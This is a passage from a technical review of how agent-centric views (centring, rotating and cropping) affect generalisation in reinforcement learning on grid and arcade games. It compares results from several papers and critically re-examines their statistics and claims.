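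The action also has to be turned back, because the policy cannot tell the two scenes apart, and "forward" means north in the first and east in the second. Without step 6, the policy would have to choose the same button in both. If all four headings were equally common, it would choose the right button for a key straight ahead at most a quarter of the time.

With step 6, the complete system's action turns with the scene. Van der Pol and colleagues built the same property into a network's weights. Their method does not need the player's heading, and it can also cover mirror images. Turning the picture does not cover mirror images, so a key ahead and to the left is still a different input from a key ahead and to the right.

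### Counting the inputs

The proof applies only when everything in the input moves together, but within a level the player and the key can change position while the walls stay fixed. A small example shows how much this matters, using numbers from direct counting rather than from any of the papers.

In a 9 by 9 grid that contains only a key and a player, the player can be in any of 81 cells, the key can be in any of the other 80, and the player can face four ways. That makes 81 × 80 × 4 = 25,920 situations, and a static view shows each one as a different picture.

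| View | Distinct inputs, edges hidden | Distinct inputs, edges visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 25,920 | 25,920 |
| Centred | 1,152 | 25,920 |
| Centred and turned | 288 | 6,480 |
| Centred, turned and cropped to 5 by 5 | 25 | 361 |

Suppose first that nothing in the picture shows where the grid ends. After centring, the picture depends only on the key's offset from the player and the player's heading. The offset ranges from −8 to 8 in each direction and cannot be (0, 0), which leaves 17 × 17 − 1 = 288 possibilities, or 1,152 with the four headings. Turning the picture to match the player's heading reduces this to 288. Cropping it to 5 by 5 cells leaves 25 possibilities, because the key is either in one of the 24 cells around the player or out of view.

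If the level's edges are visible, centring the picture on the player is not enough to make different positions look the same, because the distances to the edges show which cell the player is in. Rotating the picture only divides the number of distinct observations by four.

Cropping still makes many situations produce the same input, because it hides any edge more than two cells away. Along each axis, the window can lie fully inside the grid or extend one or two cells past either end, so it covers 5, 4, 4, 3 or 3 cells of the grid. In each of the 25 combinations of the two axes, the key is either in a visible cell other than the player's or out of view, so the number of possible inputs equals the number of visible cells. Adding these up over all the combinations gives (5 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3)² = 19 × 19 = 361 inputs.

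The crop keeps the count low, but it leaves the key out of view in 20,160 of the 25,920 situations, or 78%. When the edges are also hidden, all of these situations look the same.

The table counts only exact matches, so it may understate the value of centring. Even when edges are visible, objects at the same offset from the agent appear at the same pixels in a centred picture. The network can therefore learn to rely on those pixels and ignore the edges, but it is not guaranteed to.

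### What reveals the position or direction

The map's edges are usually visible. Ye and colleagues padded their pictures with black, which shows where the map ends unless the floor is also black. The simulation code in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) fills the player's field of view with wall cells, copies in the part that overlaps the map, and then rotates the result, so a player near the edge sees a wall. Hiding the edge would remove useful information, since the player can't walk through it.

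Fixed objects also reveal the player's position when the observation is a list of coordinates. Derstroff and colleagues note that their method discards the player's absolute position, but that this is harmless in most of their games because fixed objects serve as landmarks. Those landmarks also let a policy learn habits tied to one part of the map.

In their game with only a key and a door, Ye and colleagues found that policies trained on the centred, turned and cropped view still learned to walk to the left of the map, although the view should have hidden which way that was. The researchers concluded that the player's sprite revealed the direction, because its pixels turned with the picture. Replacing the sprite with a plain square improved the test results in every experiment. Replacing all the other objects with squares as well made little further difference. The researchers also gave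 the player a random heading at the start of each episode, so that a policy could not memorise an opening sequence of moves.

Extra inputs can undo the merging. MiniGrid's observations include the player's direction, which Farama describes as an "optional compass". In the example with hidden edges, adding the direction to the centred and turned view would raise the count from 288 back to 1,152. The baseline policy in *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) receives a 9 by 9 crop around the player, the full map of 21 by 79 cells and the player's coordinates. Its designers added the crop to improve generalisation and found it important in preliminary experiments. The crop probably helped by making local patterns easier to learn. It cannot have helped by making different situations identical, because the coordinates still distinguish them.

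Convolutional networks can even detect position from the border of the image. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same small picture in the top left or bottom right of a black image. A network with a single 5 by 5 filter, followed by pooling that kept only the filter's highest output, distinguished the two positions perfectly. ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, could still do this when they added a black border of 128 pixels on every side. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) identifies the zero padding around each layer's input as a key source of this information. Networks without this padding did much worse on tasks that depend on position.

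This border effect does little harm in a centred view, where an object's position in the image is its displacement from the player. But the designer has to crop the image before the network processes it. Kayhan and van Gemert warn that cropping the feature maps afterwards can still leave absolute position in them.

### What each step discards and assumes

| Step | What it discards | What it assumes |
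| --- | --- | --- |
| Centring | The player's place on the map, unless edges or landmarks show it | One identifiable player, present at every step |
| Turning | The map's compass directions | A meaningful heading, and rules that are the same in every direction |
| Cropping | Everything outside the window | Actions whose causes and effects are mostly nearby |

Each assumption fails in some games. In table football, one side controls eleven figures, so Derstroff and colleagues centre the coordinates on the ball instead. Turning the picture makes no sense if the player has no facing direction, and in a platform game it would hide which way is down. As a problem case for cropping, Ye and colleagues describe a distant enemy that the player has to kill before it grows stronger. A cropped view might not show the enemy in time.

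The window can extend further in some directions than in others. In MiniGrid's default view, the player stands in the middle of the bottom row, so the window covers six rows ahead and nothing behind. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) shrinks this view from 7 by 7 to 5 by 5 cells. For its trained policies, it marks the removed cells as "unseen" instead of deleting them, which keeps the input the same size. The paper also points out that replacing the default view with MiniGrid's full map changes both what the agent can see and the frame of reference. A difference in score between the two views therefore can't be attributed to either change alone.

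### Finding the player

Ye and colleagues took the player's position from the game engine, which gave it only in whole cells. The player in Solarfox originally moved a seventh of a cell per frame, so they made the player seven times as fast to get accurate positions. Their Solarfox is therefore slightly different from the original game. When only pixels are available, they suggest finding the player with a simple object detector and inferring its heading from its recent actions, since a player usually has to turn before it moves.

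Derstroff and colleagues read object positions in Atari games from the emulated console's memory. They assume perfect detection and leave the effect of errors to future work. Errors could hurt performance, because misplacing the player by one cell also shifts every other object in the input by one cell.

A network can also learn to find the player. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains a model to predict from two consecutive frames which action the agent took between them. The model divides the screen into a grid and learns how much weight to give each region. The regions that help predict the action are the ones the agent controls, usually the player. Some pairs of frames don't reveal the action, for example when the player pushes against a wall, so the training data are noisy.

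Sometimes the game itself centres the view on the agent. EnvPool, a library for running many copies of a game at once, lists a Procgen setting for this, which is on by default. Even so, only four of the 16 Procgen games keep the player at a fixed point in the picture.

### Observation code written by a language model

The designer may not have to choose the observation by hand. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two short programs for each task. One turned the simulator's full state into an observation, and the other calculated the reward. The system, LIMEN, trained policies with each pair of programs and measured how often the policies completed the task. It then showed the language model the most successful programs and recent failures, and asked for an improved version.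 Each search tried 30 candidates.

In the easiest task, the agent had to pick up a blue pyramid in a 9 by 9 grid. The winning observation had 174 numbers, including the pyramid's offset and distance from the agent and three 7 by 7 maps of the agent's surroundings showing object types, colours and the pyramid. It also included the agent's absolute position and heading. The programs for two harder tasks also combined relative offsets and a local map, 5 by 5 in these tasks, with the absolute position.

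The published code centres the 7 by 7 maps on the agent but doesn't turn them, so north stays at the top. Beyond the edge of the grid, it repeats the outermost row or column instead of adding blank padding. For a four-legged robot that had to return to its starting point after being pushed, the language model did apply the rotation R(−φ) to the direction of the starting point. It also kept the unrotated direction in the observation.

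Jaswal and colleagues used the best programs to retrain policies from scratch with ten random seeds. These policies completed the three grid tasks 99%, 99% and 85% of the time. When LIMEN searched only for a reward and kept the default observation, success on the two harder tasks fell to 19% and 1%. The observation clearly mattered, but the default was already a 7 by 7 view from the agent's position. The new programs added exact offsets to the relevant objects, even those outside that view, so the gain may come from the extra information as much as from its form.

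The search was also unreliable on the hardest task. Two of five runs found programs with success rates of 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%. Thirty programs that the language model wrote without feedback averaged only 2.1% on the middle task and 0.8% on the hardest.

These programs include the absolute position as well as relative ones, but the researchers did not test them with the absolute position removed, so it is unclear whether a good observation needs it. The language model may have included it unnecessarily, because the researchers note that the model tends to write needlessly long observations when nothing penalises length.

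## A test of centring, rotating and cropping on arcade games

Ye and colleagues tested their hypothesis about agent-centric views by applying the three transformations while keeping the games, the network and the learning algorithm the same. In an early version of the paper, which covered only two games, they added that existing kinds of network might be unable to learn general policies from static views at all. The final version covers four games and omits this claim.

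### Four games and six views

| Game | Task | Training levels | Test levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple Zelda | Fetch a key and reach a door, with no walls or enemies | 1,190 with both objects on the left | 1,190 with both on the right |
| Zelda | The same, with walls and randomly moving enemies | 5 designed by people | 45 designed by people |
| Boulderdash | Collect ten diamonds and reach the exit | 5 designed by people | 50 generated |
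| Solarfox | Collect every diamond while constantly moving, and avoid bullets and the map's edges | 5 designed by people | 50 generated |

The generated levels came from generators built by Justesen and colleagues. Ye and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with A2C until the policies stopped improving, which took 200 to 400 million frames.

Cropping always centres the picture too, so the three transformations give six possible views instead of eight. The researchers trained three policies for each view of each game, 72 in total, and each policy played every level 20 times. The player started each episode with a random heading and appeared as a plain square. These are the percentages of test games won:

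| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulderdash | Solarfox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 49.0 ± 7.1 |
| Turned | 70.5 ± 10.4 | 1.1 ± 1.3 | 0.1 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 1.5 |
| Centred | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 1.0 ± 1.5 | 0.2 ± 0.5 | 86.1 ± 3.0 |
| Centred and turned | 49.0 ± 1.0 | 0.9 ± 1.4 | 0.0 ± 0.3 | 55.1 ± 12.2 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 ± 3.1 | 5.2 ± 2.8 | 0.8 ± 1.3 | 90.7 ± 6.8 |
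| Centred, turned and cropped | 62.9 ± 3.6 | 22.0 ± 4.5 | 1.0 ± 1.3 | 86.4 ± 3.8 |

Ye and colleagues describe the figures after the ± signs as standard deviations between the three policies, and take the low values as a sign of stable training. That description cannot be right for every entry. In Boulderdash, the centred and turned view has an average of 0.0% and a standard deviation of 0.3. An average that rounds to 0.0% is below 0.05%, and three win rates with an average that low cannot have a standard deviation above 0.09. A standard deviation of 0.3 is possible if each of the 60 passes through the test levels (20 per policy) counts as a separate result. A single win in 3,000 games would then give an average of 0.03% and a standard deviation of 0.26. If so, many of these figures mostly measure luck in individual games and are weak evidence that training was stable.

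The paper also doesn't report how a random policy scores, or whether the trained policies sampled actions or chose them greedily during testing. These omissions matter little for the large differences, but they make the scores of a few per cent hard to interpret.

### Turning the picture in Simple Zelda

In Simple Zelda, policies scored at least 99.9% in training with every view, so the test scores reflect generalisation alone. Policies did badly on the test levels unless the view turned with the player. A turning view makes keys appear in every part of the picture, so the policy has to learn to approach them wherever they appear, even though every key in training is on the same side of the map.

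Rotating the view should arguably have worked even better than it did. The number of levels, 1,190, is 35 × 34, which fits 35 possible cells for the key and 34 remaining cells for the door. If the cells on the two sides of the player form matching blocks, every test level is a training level rotated by 180 degrees. A policy with a rotated view would then get the same pictures in the test as in training, and it should win just as often once its actions are rotated back. But the best test score was 70.5%, so something in the picture, or in how the game responded to the actions, must still have differed between the two sides. Ye and colleagues don't identify the difference.

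Turning alone scored higher than all three changes together, but the researchers consider the two results close because the score for turning alone varied widely. The lower score of 49.0% for the centred and turned view is harder to explain by such variation. The player starts in the middle of the map, so centring adds little at the start of an episode. Centring also makes each object smaller in the network's input, which may have made the key and the door harder to recognise.

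### The heading hidden in the player's sprite

With the original artwork, policies kept moving the player to the left of the map even after all three transformations, because the player's sprite showed how far the picture had been rotated.

Suppose the game draws the player as an upright figure whichever way the player faces. When the player faces right, the program turns the picture a quarter turn anticlockwise, so the figure's head points left and the left side of the map is at the bottom. When the player faces down, the head points down and the left side of the map is on the right. In every case, the left side of the map is a quarter turn anticlockwise from the figure's head. A policy that learns this rule can walk left on the map without looking for the key.

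The plain square removed this cue, but Ye and colleagues give no scores for the original sprite, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They see the problem as a weakness of the network, which relied on tiny details of an object, much as Song and colleagues' policies relied on a scoreboard.

Drawing the player as a plain square also complicates the comparison between views, because a square doesn't show which way the player is facing. In the unrotated views, the policy could only infer the heading from recent movement. In the rotated views, the player always faces up. The heading matters in Zelda because the sword strikes in that direction. Some of the benefit of rotation may therefore come from showing the policy the heading, rather than from making similar situations look alike.

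### Zelda needed cropping and turning together

In Zelda, agents with the static view won 0.4% of the test games, and centring or turning the whole map made almost no difference. Cropping raised the win rate to 5.2%, and cropping and turning together raised it to 22.0%. The gain from turning the cropped view is much larger than the spread in either win rate, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

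The researchers suggest that a cropped view contains patterns that recur in other levels. A policy that sees the whole map can recognise each of the five training levels by its walls, even when the view is centred and turned. A 5 by 5 crop often shows only a short corridor or a corner of a kind found in many levels. Turning the crop makes each pattern useful in four orientations. This would explain why turning helped only after cropping, although the researchers did not test the explanation directly.

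*PCGRL+* (2024) offers related evidence that a centred view of a whole map can still reveal the player's position. Its agents learned to build game levels tile by tile. Those with a centred view of the full map did poorly on larger maps, probably because they had learned to infer their coordinates from the border tiles around the map.

Cropping lowered the scores on the training levels in Zelda. These are the percentages of training games won:

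| View | Zelda | Boulderdash | Solarfox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 76.7 | 19.0 | 87.7 |
| Turned | 81.0 | 12.3 | 29.5 |
| Centred | 78.7 | 30.0 | 87.0 |
| Centred and turned | 75.0 | 28.3 | 74.0 |
| Centred and cropped | 66.7 | 8.3 | 95.7 |
| Centred, turned and cropped | 65.7 | 10.7 | 85.5 |

A likely reason is that the crop hides the key, the door and enemies whenever they are more than two cells away. The policy's memory covers only its last four frames, so it can't use an earlier sighting of the door. It also can no longer use the shortcut of recognising the level and following a memorised route.

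The drop in the generalisation gap overstates the improvement in test scores, because training scores also fell. In Zelda, the gap fell from 76.3 points with the static view to 43.7 with centring, rotating and cropping. Of that 32.6-point fall, 21.6 points came from winning more test games and 11.0 from winning fewer training games. With only centring and cropping, most of the fall came from the lower training score.

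The win rates may also not reflect everything the policies learned. According to *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, the game gives 2 points for killing an enemy but only 1 each for taking the key and reaching the door. Policies are trained to score points, so one can do well by fighting and still not win. Justesen and colleagues saw something like this in their own Zelda policies, which reliably killed enemies but only sometimes took the key and left. A policy that behaves this way on a new level has learned something that generalises, but its win rate may be close to zero.

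Zelda is also hard for reasons unrelated to the view. Its three types of enemy move at different speeds. When *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* tested A2C on two levels that together contained all three types, the policies never won, even on those levels. Those policies trained for only 50 million frames, far fewer than Ye and colleagues used.

### Centring nearly closed the gap in Solarfox

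Solarfox gives the clearest evidence for centring. With the static view, policies won 87.7% of the training games and 49.0% of the test games. With the centred view, they won 87.0% and 86.1%. Centring therefore improved performance on new levels but not on the training levels.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to the importance of relative positions in Solarfox, where the player has to stay away from the edges and the bullets while moving towards the diamonds. Cropping the centred view raised the test score slightly further, to 90.7%.

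Rotating the picture lowered the test score in all three comparisons. It worked especially badly with the static view, where the policies won only 29.5% of the training games, so they had trouble learning the game at all. The researchers suggest that rotating without centring made relative positions harder to extract. Without centring, the player's place in the picture jumps with every turn. A player near the top left of the map appears at the top left when facing up, but at the bottom left after turning right. The policy also sees four frames at once to detect movement. If the program rotated each frame to match the player's heading at that moment, all the objects would seem to jump whenever the player turned.

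Rotating the view also hides a useful regularity. Enemies in Solarfox fire from the top and bottom of the map, so bullets have a fixed orientation in the static view. In a rotated view, bullets can come from any side, depending on the player's heading.

The test levels may also have been relatively similar to the training levels, which may help explain why policies with the static view won almost half of the test games. Justesen and colleagues found that the human-designed Solarfox levels fell into two of the three clusters of generated levels. In their experiments, policies with an ordinary view had already transferred well from generated to human-designed Solarfox levels.

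### Boulderdash was too hard for a useful comparison

With every view, the policies won at most 1.0% of the Boulderdash test games, or about 30 of 3,000. They had not learned the game properly even in training, since they won only 30.0% of the training games with the best view.

Ye and colleagues think the main problem is that the screen doesn't show how many diamonds the player has collected. A policy without memory can't count them, so the only way it can guarantee having enough is to collect every diamond on the map, which is impossible in some levels. A cropped view makes this worse because it also hides most of the remaining diamonds. The researchers suggest adding a counter to the screen or a memory to the network.

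The test levels also differed from the training levels. Justesen and colleagues found that the human-designed Boulderdash levels have a fixed amount of open space, while the generated ones are more varied and look like caves. Low scores on the generated levels could come from this difference, the missing diamond count or the view. Win rates cannot separate these causes, because a policy that collects nine diamonds and then dies scores zero, as does one that collects none.

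### The claim of beating up to 90% of new levels

The Zelda results support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that all three transformations are important, but the results as a whole do not. Rotating the picture reduced the scores in Solarfox, centring reduced the score of the rotated view in Simple Zelda, and the differences in Boulderdash are too small to interpret.

The conclusion describes a narrow view in which the agent always faces forward, then states that an agent trained on five levels can beat up to 90% of new ones. The only matching result is 90.7% in Solarfox, from a view that was centred and cropped but not rotated. The view described in the conclusion scored 86.4% there. Solarfox also had by far the strongest baseline, as the static view won 49.0% of the test games. In Zelda, which also had five training levels, the best policies still lost 78% of the test games.

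The results support the more limited hypothesis that changing only the view can greatly improve generalisation, though which change helps depends on the game. In Solarfox, baseline policies with a static view won about half of the new levels, which contradicts the stronger idea in the early version of the paper. Ye and colleagues suggest that more training levels, a larger network or memory might improve the weak scores in Zelda and Boulderdash, but they tested none of these.

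Later researchers have cited the paper without these qualifications. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) cites it and one other study for the general claim that egocentric frames of reference "promote generalization" in reinforcement learning. Its agents therefore saw a view centred on themselves, extending five cells in each direction. The human players saw a static view because people in pilot tests found the moving picture confusing.

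### Griddly's test on three training levels

Later experiments with small agent-centric views had mixed results. In *CROP* (2023), policies trained on reduced views played an unseen maze almost optimally, while policies that saw the full maze did well early in training and then overfitted. However, this part of the experiment used only one unseen maze.

*Griddly* (Bamford, Huang and Lucas, 2021) reports much less success with six puzzle and maze games adapted from GVGAI. Griddly is a fast engine for grid games that lets the designer set the size of the view and whether it follows and turns with the player. Here the agent saw a 5 by 5 block of cells and was in the middle of the bottom row, so it could see four cells ahead and two to either side. The input gave the type of object in each cell, not its artwork.

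They trained a network with global average pooling for 10 million steps on three levels of each game. The learning algorithm was PPO with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar observations. They then tested the policies on two other levels:

| Game | Score on level 1 | Maximum | Score on level 3 | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters | 0.00 | 8 | 0.70 | 9 |
| Cook Me Pasta | 4.00 | 25 | 0.00 | 25 |
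| Bait | −0.09 | 7 | 1.78 | 42 |
| Sokoban 2 | 0.00 | 3 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Zen Puzzle | 23.00 | 34 | 10.90 | 23 |
| Labyrinth | 0.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The policies solved only one of the twelve test levels, a maze in Labyrinth. In Zen Puzzle, they earned a good share of the points without finishing either level. The player scores by stepping on coloured tiles but can't step on the same tile twice, so a player can easily collect many points and then get stuck.

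The paper lists levels 0, 1 and 4 as training levels and levels 1 and 3 as test levels, so level 1 appears in both sets. Each game has five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and the paper describes both test levels as unseen, so the training levels were probably 0, 2 and 4. If the policies did train on level 1, the results are even worse, because they did not solve it in any of the six games. The solved maze was level 3, which is unseen in either case.

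These results show that a small agent-centric view is not enough for good generalisation, but they don't show whether it helped, because Bamford and colleagues did not run the same test with a static view. They also don't report how well the policies played the three training levels, so some policies may have failed because they had not learned the game. In separate experiments, they trained policies on one level at a time for 1.28 million steps. In Clusters, even these policies never scored more than 3 points on their training level.

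The single-level experiments do compare views in Labyrinth. Policies that saw the whole maze failed in all 15 runs, which covered five mazes and three ways of drawing them. Policies with a partial, agent-centric view solved the maze in 3 of 15 runs, and some had learned to follow the walls. However, the two groups also had different controls. The first moved up, down, left or right, while the second turned or moved forward. The comparison also uses the mazes the policies trained on, so it is evidence of how easily they learned, not how well they generalised.

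## Whether the centred frame or the smaller window does the work

Cropping a picture around the player keeps the player in the same place in the input and also hides most of the level. Either change could explain better scores on unseen levels. When Ye and colleagues separated centring from cropping, centring was almost enough by itself in Solarfox, but scores in Zelda improved only with cropping.

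Many other comparisons change both the frame and the window size at once. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, DQN agents had to cross a small MiniGrid room with moving obstacles. They succeeded in 90.7% of episodes with the usual 7 by 7 view and 87.3% with a 5 by 5 view, but only 4.7% with a map of the whole room that did not move or turn with the agent. Shrinking the agent-centric view made little difference, which suggests that the change of frame caused the drop, but the full map also showed more of the room, which may have contributed. In a task that required remembering an earlier cue, the agents did best with the 5 by 5 view (49%), then the full map (40%) and then the 7 by 7 view (22%). These averages come from three runs each, which varied widely, and they measure how well the agents learned a task, not how well they handled new kinds of level.

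An experimenter can separate the effects of centring and window size by centring the view without hiding any of the level, or by changing the size of a view that is already centred.

### Centring a view that hides nothing

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained agents to follow short written instructions. One task took place in a 9-by-9-cell room, seen from above. In "lifting" episodes, the agent had to walk to a named object. In "putting" episodes, it had to fetch a named object and carry it to a bed. The agent practised lifting with ten objects but putting with only three of them, and was then tested on putting the other seven on the bed.

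They trained five agents for each view, and also built a version of the task in a simulated 3D room:

| View | Whole room visible | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, fixed, 9 by 9 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| Grid, centred, 5 by 5 | No | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.14 |
| Grid, centred, twice the room's width | Yes | – | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
| 3D room, first-person | No | 0.99 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |

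The first two rows alone are not enough to tell whether centring or the smaller window improved accuracy. The 5 by 5 view often hides the bed, so the agent has to remember the bed's location, and Hill and colleagues considered whether this made its behaviour more robust. In the third row, the larger view keeps the agent in the centre but always shows the whole room, and the agents did at least as well with it as with the small one. Centring therefore raised accuracy by 0.24 with nothing hidden, and hiding part of the room added no measurable benefit.

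The evidence that centring helps is stronger than the evidence that hiding part of the room makes little difference. The gain from centring is about 3.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. With five agents per view, the difference of 0.04 between the two centred views has a 95% margin of error of about 0.15, so hiding part of the room could still help or hurt moderately. The larger view also had a lower resolution, 7 pixels per cell instead of 9. As a control, Hill and colleagues ran a fixed view of the same size, but they don't report its score. However, the lower resolution seems more likely to reduce accuracy than to raise it.

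In the fixed view, any object the agent picked up also covered it, so the policy had to remember which object on the screen was the agent. The centred view avoids this problem because the agent is always in the middle. To test whether this explained the difference between the views, the researchers drew the agent as a white background behind whatever it was carrying. Accuracy with the fixed view was 0.38 with this change and 0.42 without it, so the missing information was apparently not the cause. The control is imperfect, because an object on a white background is also unfamiliar to an agent that has practised carrying only three objects. Hill and colleagues suggest that three examples may not have been enough for the network to learn to tell the agent from its load.

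Centring probably helps because the network flattens its feature maps and so has separate weights for each part of the picture. In the centred view, a carried object always appears in the same place, so the network can use the same weights to compare it with the instruction, whereas in the fixed view the object can appear in any of 81 cells. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

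The test measured whether agents could combine a familiar verb with a familiar object. The room and the rules stayed the same, so the result is only weak evidence about unseen levels. The benefit may also depend on the task. When agents only had to find objects with new combinations of colour and shape, they already scored 0.91 with the fixed grid view, compared with 0.97 in the 3D room, and the difference was not statistically significant.

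The similar scores in the 3D room and the centred grid don't prove that the frame accounts for all of the benefit of 3D either. In a separate experiment, an agent that could move around a 3D room chose the right object in every test episode, while a nearly identical network that saw only the first image scored 0.80. Seeing objects from many distances and angles evidently helped too.

### New goal positions in an empty room

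*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) changed only the frame, in an even simpler task and with a test closer to an unseen level. The agent walks to a goal in an empty, walled room of 5 by 5 cells. Each game has its own starting cell and goal cell. Charniak trained policies on between 1 and 16 games, then tested them on 10 games whose goals were in cells that had never held a goal in training. The centred version extends the grid from 7 by 7 cells, including the walls, to 11 by 11, so that the whole room is always visible.

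The policy is a single layer with no convolution, so it has the same weakness as a flattened network. In the fixed view, an agent that learns not to walk into the left wall from one row has to learn it again in the next row. In the centred view, a wall to the agent's left always appears in the same entry of the input, so the agent only has to learn this once.

These are averages over 20 repetitions. "Extra moves" counts the moves beyond the shortest route in completed games:

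| Training games | Fixed view, completed | Centred view, completed | Fixed view, extra moves | Centred view, extra moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 28% | 90% | 14.6 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 24% | 93% | 13.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 26% | 88% | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 20% | 62% | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 18% | 35% | 8.9 | 8.0 |

The paper badly needs a random baseline but doesn't include one. Each game allows 100 moves, and the room is so small that an agent moving at random would reach the goal in time in roughly 80% of games. This figure comes from a random-walk calculation, not from Charniak's experiments. The fixed-view policies did far worse than random because they had learned to head for the places where goals used to be and stayed near them. With four or more training games, the centred policies completed somewhat more games than a random agent would. Their skill is clearer from the length of their routes,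 since random movement would take about 30 extra moves.

Charniak's explanation for why centring helps is that the same weights apply wherever the agent stands. This is the explanation left after ruling out two others. Centring cannot have helped by making different positions look identical, because the walls remain visible in the centred view and still show exactly which cell the agent is in. It also did not help by shrinking the network, because the larger grid needs about two and a half times as many weights.

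Centring helped much less with a single training game, in which the goal always lies in the same direction from the starting position. A policy can learn to move in that direction instead of learning to seek the goal, like the policy that always walked left in Simple Zelda. When Charniak also built rotations and reflections into the weights, the completion rate after one training game rose from 35% to 89%.

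### Changing the size of a centred window

The best evidence on window size comes from agents that build levels instead of playing them. In *Scaling, Control and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Level Generators* (also known as *PCGRL+*), Earle, Jiang and Togelius (2024) trained agents that visit the tiles of a map one by one. At each stop, the agent can replace the tile, for example turning floor into wall, and it earns a reward if the edit improves the level. In the Dungeon task, a good level has a route of the requested length from the player to a key and on to a door, with a few enemies at a safe distance.

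Every view was centred on the tile being edited, and only the window's size varied. Border tiles filled any space beyond the map. The agents trained on 16 by 16 maps, which a 31 by 31 window always shows in full, and the researchers then tested them on maps of other sizes.

A larger window normally needs a larger network, which could affect the scores by itself. *SCRIMP* (2023), a study of many agents finding paths through the same map, had this problem: larger views required more weights and took longer to train. Its agents did best with a view of size 5, with which 128 of them succeeded in 72% of trials on a 40 by 40 map. Earle and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding units to the networks with smaller windows until all the networks had nearly the same number of weights. These are the average rewards in Dungeon:

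| Window | 16 by 16 maps (training size) | 24 by 24 maps | 32 by 32 maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 by 3 | 188 ± 9 | 373 ± 3 | 583 ± 31 |
| 5 by 5 | 193 ± 17 | 296 ± 6 | 517 ± 1 |
| 8 by 8 | 181 ± 15 | 316 ± 18 | 521 ± 7 |
| 16 by 16 | 183 ± 8 | 266 ± 11 | 452 ± 24 |
| 31 by 31 (full view) | 207 ± 21 | 277 ± 5 | 491 ± 16 |

Rewards are comparable only within a column, because larger maps have room for longer routes. The full view scored highest at the training size, but its lead is within the spread of the results. On the largest maps, the 3 by 3 window scored 19% higher than the full view. All these views keep the agent's tile in the same place, so the centred frame cannot explain the difference.

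The claim in the paper's introduction that smaller windows "always" improve generalisation to new sizes is too strong. The 16 by 16 window did worst on the largest maps, 39 points below the full view. Before the researchers equalised the numbers of weights, the two scored almost the same, 490 and 492. In a simpler version of Dungeon without a requested route length, a 15 by 15 window scored 498 and the full view 493, a difference smaller than the spread. The advantage was mainly limited to windows of 8 by 8 tiles or smaller. Even that advantage nearly disappeared on rectangular test maps of random shapes up to 32 by 32, where all five averages fell between 134 and 145.

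A second task, Maze, gave a clearer pattern. The agent had to build a long route between a player and a door whose random positions it couldn't change. Here the researchers did not equalise the networks:

| Window | 16 by 16 maps (training size) | 24 by 24 maps | 32 by 32 maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 by 8 | 22 | 45 | 59 |
| 16 by 16 | 48 | 40 | 20 |
| 24 by 24 | 42 | 19 | 0 |
| 31 by 31 (full view) | 51 | −10 | −15 |

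The full view performed more than twice as well as the smallest window on maps of the training size, but failed completely on larger maps. Training on rectangles of many shapes, none larger than 16 by 16, did not fix this. The full view's reward on 32 by 32 maps was still −16, compared with 30 for the 8 by 8 window.

### Borders as coordinates

Earle and colleagues think that agents with a full view use the border tiles as coordinates, which lets them fill in a memorised design in one pass over the map. On a larger map, the borders are no longer where they were in training, so the design doesn't fit. An agent with a small window rarely sees a border, so it has to learn to improve a map using only the tiles nearby.

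Counting the tiles from which no border is visible supports part of this account. On a 16 by 16 map, a 3 by 3 window shows no border from 196 of the 256 tiles (77%), an 8 by 8 window from 81 (32%), and a 16 by 16 window from only one, near the middle. The 16 by 16 window therefore reveals the agent's exact position everywhere on the training map, as the full view does, while showing less of the level, so it is unsurprising that it generalised no better than the full view.

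But the account fits Maze better than Dungeon. On a 32 by 32 map, the 16 by 16 window shows only arrangements of borders that also occurred in training, although a view with no borders, which was extremely rare in training, now occurs at 28% of the tiles. With the 31 by 31 window, the arrangement is new at every tile except the four corners. The larger window should therefore suffer more, and in Maze it did. In Dungeon, the 16 by 16 window scored lower, so something else must also affect the results. The researchers did not test the account directly, which they could have done by removing the border tiles, for example.

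### Later tests of window size

Earle, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem*, repeated the comparison with up to three agents editing the same map, and gave the agents memory through a recurrent network. With three agents, the scores on the largest maps were 375 for the 3 by 3 window, 290 for the 16 by 16 window and 260 for the full view. The 3 by 3 window also had the highest score at the training size, with 133 compared with 104 for the 16 by 16 window and 117 for the full view.

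A broader set of Maze experiments gave less consistent results. The researchers combined one, two or three agents with three limits on the number of steps. On square maps of 32 by 32 tiles, the 3 by 3 window did best in seven of the nine combinations. The 16 by 16 window did best in the other two, both with a single agent, by 127 to 97 and 125 to 102. That window had come last in the 2024 Dungeon results, so the best window size evidently depends on the set-up. The full view came last in eight of the nine combinations.

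A small window may hurt level-building agents less than game-playing agents. Earle and colleagues point out that a level-building agent can leave signals for itself in the map, because its earlier edits are still there when it returns. A game-playing agent usually can't mark the map, so without memory it has no record of a door that has left its view.

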